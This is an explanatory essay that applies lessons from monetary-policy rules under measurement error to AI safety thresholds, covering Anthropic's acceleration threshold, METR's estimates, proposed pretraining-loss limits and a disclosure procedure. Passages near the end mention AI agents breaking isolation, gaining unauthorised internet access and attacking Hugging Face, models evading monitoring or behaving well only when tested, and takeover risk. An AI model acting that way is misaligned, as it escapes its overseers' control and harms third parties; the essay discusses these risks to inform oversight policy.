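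A central bank that can't assign probabilities can instead choose the rule whose worst result is least bad. Orphanides and Williams compared this approach with minimising the average loss across twelve cases, which combined different assumptions about expectations and about how much the natural rates vary. The worst-case rule did slightly better in only two of the twelve, and much worse in the milder cases. The rule that minimised the average loss was already close to a difference rule (*a* = 0.96), so guarding against the worst case added little.

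### Rules that work in several models

All these results depend on a model of the economy, which may also be wrong. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland argue that a good simple rule should come reasonably close to the best result in each of several models, even if it is not the best in any of them. Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested rules this way in 1999 and 2003. According to *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023), they found that in forward-looking models, simple rules that responded gradually did almost as well as more complicated ones and were much more robust. Rules based on forecasts did not do substantially better than simple rules based on observed outcomes.

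The difference rule does not fully pass this test. Orphanides and Williams repeated their experiment in two other models, one where expectations matter more than in their main model and one where people mostly extrapolate from the past. The table compares the best difference rule for each model with the best general rule for a central bank that makes no errors.

| Model | Loss under the difference rule | Loss under the general rule at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
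|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.46 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Expectations matter more | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| People look mostly to the past | 5.13 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 5.24 |

In the backward-looking model, the difference rule produces more than twice the loss of the general rule at level 0, and a smaller loss only at level 3. A gradual change in the interest rate does not shift people's expectations in this model, so the central bank loses one of the rule's main advantages. The bank may also keep raising rates after the economy has turned, and then have to reverse course. Overconfidence still increases the loss, but ignoring the natural rates altogether is usually worse. Larger errors still make the best general rule more gradual and less responsive to the unemployment gap.

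A central bank that doesn't know which model is right can choose a compromise. Giving the three models equal weight, Orphanides and Williams found that the best difference rule responds to inflation with a coefficient of 1.28 instead of 0.35. Its losses in the three models are 1.88, 0.74 and 5.27, compared with 1.46, 0.63 and 5.13 for difference rules designed for each model. That is 29% higher in the main model but only 3% higher in the backward-looking one. The compromise limits the damage from choosing the wrong coefficients, but it can't remove the difference rule's weakness when people look to the past.

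### Yellen's and Parker's objections

A difference rule ignores useful information. If inflation is on target and unemployment is steady, it leaves the interest rate unchanged whether unemployment is 4% or 10%, even though almost any estimate of the natural rate would distinguish those two cases.

The rule can also be slow to correct a bad starting point. Suppose the interest rate is two points too high and inflation is one point below target. With b at 0.35, the inflation term lowers the rate by 0.35 points a quarter, so removing the error takes six quarters. Rising unemployment would speed up the correction, but by then people would already be losing their jobs because of the error.

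Yellen, who had been a Fed governor in the 1990s, worried more about overshooting. She recalled that when the Fed was raising interest rates in late 1994, some colleagues wanted to keep going until the economy slowed. She thought a difference rule would encourage the same reasoning, even though rate changes take a long and variable time to work. She found the Taylor rule a useful check because it implied a rate of about 6%. The Fed stopped at 6%, although financial markets had been expecting about 8%.

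Yellen also disputed Orphanides and Williams's suggestion that their rule helped to explain the success of the 1990s. In their simulation of a fall in the natural rate of unemployment, the general rule designed for perfect knowledge lowered inflation by almost six points, while the difference rule kept it much steadier. But unemployment fell for years in the 1990s, and Yellen calculated that the difference rule would have raised the interest rate to double digits by 1996. She admitted that the calculation was a little unfair, since higher rates would have changed the economy and therefore the rule's later recommendations. The Taylor rule, with fixed estimates of both natural rates, matched the Fed's decisions very closely from 1993 to mid-1998.

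She thought the comparison with overconfident rules was unfair too, because it assumed that policymakers would not correct their estimates even if inflation stayed off target for years. Real committees revise their estimates when their forecasts fail, so the largest losses in the simulations are unlikely in practice, although revision can be slow, as it was in the 1970s.

The economist Jonathan Parker, the other discussant, questioned whether simplicity was worth much and thought economists should try harder to estimate the natural rates. Parker cited a method by Robert Shimer that uses unemployment among men aged 35 to 64 to allow for changes in the age of the workforce. Its real-time and hindsight estimates hardly differed, though Parker acknowledged that this does not prove they were right. Parker also pointed out that the three models were fairly similar. The loss included a separate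 penalty for changes in the interest rate, which favours gradual rules, and Parker doubted that such changes do enough harm to justify it.

Another economist at the discussion, Gregory Mankiw, argued that the two kinds of rule are more alike than they seem. With a slight modification, the difference rule would compare unemployment with a moving average of its past values. Treating that average as a rough estimate of the natural rate makes the rule close to a Taylor rule.

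### Later tests and the inflation of 2021

*Imperfect Knowledge and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy* (Orphanides and Williams, 2008) put simple rules to a harder test by comparing them with "optimal control", which calculates the best possible policy for a given model. It tested two simple rules, both of which started from the last interest rate. One was a difference rule that responded to forecast inflation. The other, based on work by Levin, Wieland and Williams, still used an estimate of the natural rate of unemployment.

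| Situation | Optimal control | Rule with one hidden quantity | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the model and the natural rates | 6.64 | 6.98 | 7.45 |
| The public is learning, and the central bank estimates the natural rates well | 17.79 | 10.65 | 11.84 |
| The public is learning, and the central bank wrongly assumes constant natural rates | 21.89 | 10.98 | 11.84 |
| The public is learning, and the natural rates vary twice as much as the central bank thinks | 36.34 | 12.99 | 14.23 |

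*Losses use different weights from those in the 2002 study, so the two sets are not comparable.*

When everyone had perfect knowledge, the simple rules produced losses 5% and 12% higher than optimal control did. Orphanides and Williams describe this extra loss as an insurance payment. When knowledge was imperfect, the simple rules cut the loss by a third or more. Optimal control could be made almost as robust, but only by designing it for a central bank that cared much less about unemployment and stable interest rates than the real one did.

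The rule with one hidden quantity did better than the difference rule in every case tested. Its strong response to inflation limited the harm from a wrong estimate of the natural rate, so the rule could still benefit from the information in that estimate. The difference rule's loss also rose in the last row, because larger shifts in the natural rates disturb the economy even when the central bank doesn't use those rates.

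Orphanides and Williams also cite a study by Robert Tetlow that reran US policy for 1996–2003 and found that a difference rule performed very well. This weakens Yellen's objection about the late 1990s. Cochrane and colleagues report that since 2017 the Fed's Monetary Policy Report has compared the recommendations of several rules, including the Taylor rule, a difference rule and two rules adapted to periods when interest rates are near zero.

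The pandemic exposed a limit of the 2002 difference rule. US unemployment rose from under 4% in the first quarter of 2020 to 13% in the second. With d, the coefficient on the change in unemployment, at 5.96, the rule would have cut the interest rate by about 55 percentage points, then raised it by about 25 the next quarter, when unemployment fell below 9%. Orphanides and Williams chose the coefficient for ordinary fluctuations, and their simulations left out the fact that interest rates can't fall far below zero.

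Errors in the natural rates mattered much less during the inflation that followed. At the end of 2021, US inflation excluding food and energy was close to 5%, and the Fed's interest rate was still near zero. With r* at 0.5% and unemployment at its natural rate, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of about 7%. Even if r* were two points lower, it would give 5%. The difference rule's inflation term alone would have raised the interest rate by about one point a quarter. A central bank following either rule would have started raising rates well before the Fed did in March 2022. The Fed had expected much of the inflation to pass without higher rates, and neither rule includes that kind of judgement.

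## Writing thresholds and limits for AI that tolerate measurement error

AI companies mostly work with thresholds, rather than adjusting their response gradually as a central bank adjusts its interest rate. A company promises to do more about safety once some measure reaches a stated level, so a small measurement error can change its whole response. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration had its first real test in 2026, and the estimates were very close to the threshold.

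### What Anthropic's threshold requires

The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, Anthropic would meet it by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company doesn't think it is close to that. It can also meet the threshold through the pace of progress, if three conditions hold:

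- Anthropic observes or expects that its models will improve twice as fast as before, so that one year brings two years' progress.
- AI's automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

An earlier version described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified this after readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the rate of capability growth or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is much easier, as the earlier conversion from uplift to overall pace showed. Anthropic's staff reported a twofold productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.5, so the company might have crossed its threshold in late 2025 if the threshold referred to productivity.

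The definition also needs a baseline pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to roughly 15. Doubling the slower pace gives a threshold of 16 points a year, which the industry had almost reached already, while doubling the faster pace gives 30. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, so it doesn't mistake an old acceleration for a new one.

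But this choice also gives the company some room to make the threshold harder to reach. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up. Suppose those factors alone had made progress 1.3 times as fast, and Anthropic took that as its new baseline. A measured speed-up of 1.9 times would then count as only about 1.5 times (1.9/1.3).

### From "not yet" to "met"

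Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2, while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

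Anthropic then changed its position several times within a few weeks, mostly in the documents for its stock-market listing. It first wrote in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it stated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | The speed-up is less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
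| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic may imminently meet the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

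The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. METR's view is also closer to Anthropic's than it looks. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's November findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

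Seventeen weeks passed between 15 July and Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be about eight months of progress. Allowing a company to act on what it expects can shorten the delay, since benchmark scores reflect research from months earlier. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing, and Anthropic did not state which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

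The announcement was also easy to miss. Zinner found no separate notice of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The Norwegian opinion piece *Trygg KI* (Wold, 2026) cites the filing as a reason not to assume that AI development will slow by itself.

### Whether an estimate of 1.9 is high enough to act on

METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because a speed-up is a ratio, the error is easier to measure on a log scale. The top of the interval is ln(2.8/1.9) = 0.39 above the estimate, which is about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.2. The threshold of 2 is only ln(2/1.9) = 0.05 above the estimate, or a quarter of a standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, there is very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more.

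This calculation assumes METR chose the right analysis. If we use 1.4 instead, the estimate that includes all developers' models, and assume the same standard error, the chance falls to about 4%. An analyst who thought there was a one-in-three chance that this second analysis was the right one would put the overall chance at about 28%.

If the chance of a real doubling is 40%, "probably not crossed" and "plausibly crossed" are both true. Whether to act then depends on the harm from a false alarm, F, and the harm from a miss, M. Acting is better when the chance of a real doubling exceeds F/(F + M). At 40%, acting is better if a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

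The next table shows the lowest estimate that should justify acting, for different costs. The last column shows how that estimate changes if better data halve the standard error.

| Harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance of a doubling exceeds | Act if the estimate reaches | With half the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 67% | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
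| 1.5 times | 40% | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.44 | 1.70 |

A company that waits for an estimate of 2 therefore assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act at an estimate of 1.55, and METR's estimate is well above that.

The other conditions in Anthropic's policy lower the probability somewhat. The requirement that AI be a plausible cause is easily met, since METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to it. It is harder to judge whether the trend will bring even greater acceleration. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent this, but some published estimates of the returns to software research are above the level needed for self-acceleration and others are below it. If someone puts the chance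 of further acceleration at 60%, the chance that both conditions hold is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. Acting is then justified if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The costs also depend on the action taken. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. These steps are fairly cheap, and the company could stop them later. A long pause in training would cost far more if it turned out to be unnecessary.

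Suppose that extra monitoring causes 1 unit of harm if there is no real acceleration and prevents 20 units if there is. It is worth starting at a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. If a pause causes 60 units of harm in the first case and prevents 60 in the second, it is worth starting at 50%. At a probability of 40%, a company facing these tradeoffs should begin the monitoring and prepare for a pause, but not start it. A policy that ties every response to the same threshold would have to start both or neither. It also makes sense for the response to grow with the evidence, since nothing special happens at exactly 2.

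### Who should have to prove it

Many rules assign a burden of proof instead of stating the costs. With a standard error of 0.2, a regulator who had to show with 95% confidence that the pace had at least doubled would need an estimate of about 2.8. A company that had to show with the same confidence that the pace had not doubled would need an estimate below about 1.4. Between those values, neither can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. Most of METR's estimates for Anthropic are in that range.

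The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that only the company can reduce the uncertainty. If outsiders have to prove an acceleration, the company benefits from keeping its data secret, because larger errors make the proof harder. If the company has to prove that its pace has not doubled, it has a reason to share its data, since halving the standard error would let it continue with an estimate of up to 1.7 instead of 1.4.

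In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, though METR had not shown that the risk was high. Such a finding requires the company to produce better evidence before it goes on if the company has the burden of proof, but changes nothing if outsiders have it.

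However, placing a heavy burden of proof on the company produces many false alarms. If a company must act whenever its estimated speed-up reaches 1.44 times, a company whose true speed-up is 1.2 times will have to act after about 18% of assessments. With four independent assessments a year, it would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Companies would soon want to abandon a rule if false alarms repeatedly stopped their training runs. The burden should therefore be on the company for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring or outside audits. A long pause can reasonably require stronger evidence that the acceleration is real, though still much less than 95% confidence if failing to detect it could be catastrophic.

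### Successive limits on pretraining loss

A limit on how capable a model may be doesn't require an estimate of how fast capability is growing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind when he published the company's record of pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Developers would agree not to train beyond a first limit, set by loss and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI better. They would state in advance what they had to achieve, such as a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning, and would move on to the next limit once they had achieved it.

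If the steps are equal, the rule is:

next limit = last limit − step, if developers have shown the agreed safeguards

next limit = last limit, if they have not

Suppose loss is now 0.76, the limit is 0.72 and the safeguard will take 12 months to develop. The table uses the two speeds that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's record, and a third that is twice the recent one.

| Fall in loss per year | Time to reach the limit | Wait for the safeguard |
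|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (until February 2026) | 22 months | None |
| 0.156 (since then) | 3 months | 9 months |
| 0.312 | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |

Nobody has to know which row is true for the limit to work. If progress is slow, the safeguard is ready first and the limit delays nothing. If progress is fast, the limit holds it back until the safeguard is ready. A false alarm about the growth regime is therefore much less of a problem than it would be with a threshold that depends on the pace of progress.

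In this respect the proposal resembles a difference rule for interest rates, which starts from the last rate and needs no estimate of the natural rates. But a difference rule keeps correcting the interest rate until inflation is back on target, so a bad starting point does only temporary damage. If developers set the first loss limit too loosely, by contrast, they will not be able to detect the mistake from the loss figures.

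The proposal also still depends on how dangerous a model with a given loss would be, which is unknown. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Small steps reduce, but don't eliminate, the harm from this ignorance.

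The computing power used in training is easier to measure than loss, but a fixed limit on it becomes looser every year as better methods get more out of the same computing power. If software efficiency triples annually, a model trained within that limit two years from now will match one trained with nine times as much computing power today. A limit on loss accounts for these improvements, at least for pretraining.

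Loss is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but the second splits it into 20% more tokens, a loss of 0.76 for the first becomes 0.63 for the second, which would seem to be below Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem. A third party would also have to test every model on the same text, using text that none of the companies had trained on.

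### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared limits and agreed that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks in using loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives the details.

Loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal index (137 compared with 149). A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

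Companies could also easily avoid the limit by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's reply, adds that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

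Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss:

- the overall capability of the finished model
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

The items on Kaplan's list would fill the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, but they are harder to measure. Reasonable estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and even people with access to the company's records disagree about how much of the speedup is due to AI. An index of overall capability has no natural units and needs new tests as the old ones saturate. A model's ability to evade monitoring may be the hardest to measure, since a model that was good at it might hide that ability during the test.

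Developers who use several measures also have to decide how to combine them. Suppose there are four, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, and that their errors are independent. If any one measure can trigger the limit, the chance of a false alarm is 19% and the chance of a miss is 0.2%. If all four must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of a miss rises to 59%. Real measures share some of their errors, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

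Letting any one of the four measures trigger the limit also makes the limit harder to game, because a company would have to manipulate all four to avoid it. If all four had to agree, manipulating one would be enough.

### Gaming and unused progress

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also examined Pachocki's proposal. Its *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z.

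An auditor would notice that, but a smaller flaw could be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70. If its developer makes it assign a probability of only 0.1% to the correct token in one case out of a hundred, those cases have a loss of 6.9 each, and the average rises to:

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.76

The model now seems no better at prediction than the previous generation, although its other 99% of predictions are as good as before.

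Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could make the model's ordinary loss misleading. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would decide whether such training counted as gaming.

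Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused progress. While a limit holds, researchers can keep finding better training methods without using them. If developers later lift the limit, or one of them breaks it, they can use all of these methods at once. Thieves could also steal the methods, or staff could leak them, which would help companies that had not agreed to any limit.

Suppose loss stays at a limit of 0.72 for a year while new methods would have allowed it to fall by 0.156. If developers then remove the limit, their next large models could reach about 0.56, possibly within a few months. If they only lower the limit by 0.04, they must stop at 0.68 until the next safeguard is in place. Successive limits therefore control the catch-up better than a temporary pause, provided that developers keep to them. OpenAI may have caught up rapidly in this way in 2026, when, on one account, its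 loss fell so quickly because the company was finally using two years of accumulated ideas.

A limit also makes it harder to tell whether research is steady or accelerating, because loss stays flat in both cases while the limit holds. After developers relax the limit, loss may fall suddenly even if the pace of research hasn't changed. Anyone tracking that pace would need other data, such as how well new methods perform in small experiments.

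Most ways of slowing AI create similar backlogs. A company that moves computing power from capability research to safety can later move it back. If it delays releases, it builds up a stock of stronger unreleased models. Larsen and colleagues argue that a backlog makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. They would also prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods, although auditors would find that harder to check than a model's loss.

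They also think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build even more capable systems without breaking the limit. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. This seems fair, since a limit on loss would slow one important source of progress and give companies practice in checking one another, but could not guarantee that overall capability stayed below any particular level.

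### How far the comparison with central banks holds

Central banks can usually reverse their mistakes. If the Federal Reserve had been wrong about productivity in 1996, it could have raised interest rates a few months later. The inflation of the 1970s did lasting harm, but policymakers eventually brought it down. Some mistakes with AI might be irreversible. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. More capable systems might establish themselves on computers outside their developers' control.

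Economists judge a monetary rule by its average loss over many quarters, so good quarters can make up for bad ones. Rules for AI can't be judged this way, because good periods can't make up for a loss of control. If each of ten decisions has an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%.

Delay could be just as serious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's view in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that developers should pause until alignment and security are much better. On that timeline, an observer who needs a year of readings to detect a speed-up might be too late. But the cost formula becomes less useful if the harm of a miss is treated as unlimited, because F/(F + M) then approaches zero and any probability would justify any response, however costly. The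 formula works better for comparing particular measures, with an estimate of how much of the harm each would prevent.

Companies also produce most of the evidence about themselves. A central bank gets unemployment and inflation figures from statisticians who have little to gain from a particular result, but an AI company may want to understate its acceleration to avoid restrictions, or overstate it to attract investors. Chan and Huamani note that AI companies have been the main source of information about AI's risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration in a document for investors, where a misleading statement can have legal consequences. Those consequences are a good argument for making such disclosures compulsory.

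No one controls the pace of AI the way a central bank controls its interest rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that some of the strongest safeguards may be difficult or impossible for one company to introduce alone. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all five do is 59%, and one exception may persuade the others to give up. Sam Altman of OpenAI has pointed to the White House Accords, an agreement among the labs to establish safety standards, but someone would still need to enforce a loss limit.

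Some lessons from monetary policy still apply despite these differences, and a few apply more strongly. Central banks did more harm by underestimating their measurement errors than by overestimating them, and this matters even more when a mistake may be permanent. Policies that work tolerably well in several models are also better when nobody knows whether growth is steady, stepped-up or self-accelerating. Relying on observed quantities is still wise, but only if the companies can't easily manipulate them.

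Gradual adjustment needs more care with AI than with interest rates. Small rate changes work partly because people expect more of them, which moves long-term rates as well. Self-accelerating AI progress won't slow down because people expect tighter rules. If regulators tighten their rules slightly each year, progress may outpace them, so the size of each step should depend on AI capability rather than a fixed schedule.

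The difference rule's ability to correct itself carries over least well to AI. A central bank can see from inflation that its policy is wrong, usually before the damage becomes severe. AI developers may get a similar warning from failed safety tests and minor incidents. But if models learn to recognise tests and behave well in them, test results could look reassuring while the danger grows.

### A procedure for companies and regulators

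Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argue that governments must plan in advance and act on those plans as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They suggest that governments consider requiring standardised reports on AI research and fund independent measurement. The following procedure applies that advice to thresholds and limits.

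1. **Keep every version of the data.** Each time a company or evaluator calculates a score, it should save the result with the date, the test questions, the settings and the list of models. Later corrections should go into a new version. Anyone can then compare the real-time estimate with the hindsight one and learn how large the errors usually are. The record should include forecasts, so that a company that says it has met a threshold "by expectation" can later be judged on what happened.

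2. **Register the test before seeing the results.** The company and the evaluator should agree on the measure, the baseline period, the models to include and the statistical method, and publish them. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a speed-up of 1.9 times can look for an analysis that gives 1.1 or 2.9. They can still report other analyses, but should label them as additional. The registration should also state what the company will do at each level of probability.

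3. **Act before the estimate reaches the threshold.** The margin should reflect both the measurement error and the relative harm of a miss. With a standard error of 0.2 and a miss three times as harmful as a false alarm, a threshold of 2 calls for action at 1.75. Old data require a further margin. If the true speed-up is rising from 1.5 to 2 over six months and the data are four months old, they understate it by about 0.3, so the company should act at roughly 1.4.

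4. **Set review dates that nobody has to request.** A review might take place every three months or whenever loss has fallen by 0.02, whichever comes first. At OpenAI's pace before 2026 the calendar would decide, but at its recent pace a review would be due about every seven weeks. If a review doesn't happen on time, existing limits should stay in force and any temporary permission to exceed them should end. Reviewers should also be able to relax a limit that has proved unnecessary.

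5. **Give outsiders access to the evidence.** Evaluators need the original data, the forecasts, unreleased models and staff who can answer questions, and the company should not be able to choose or dismiss them on its own. It can keep sensitive details secret, but the evaluators should be free to publish their conclusion, a range for each important figure and a statement of how much the conclusion depends on redacted evidence. If they can't get the data they need, they should use a larger standard error, which would lower the estimate at which the company has to act.
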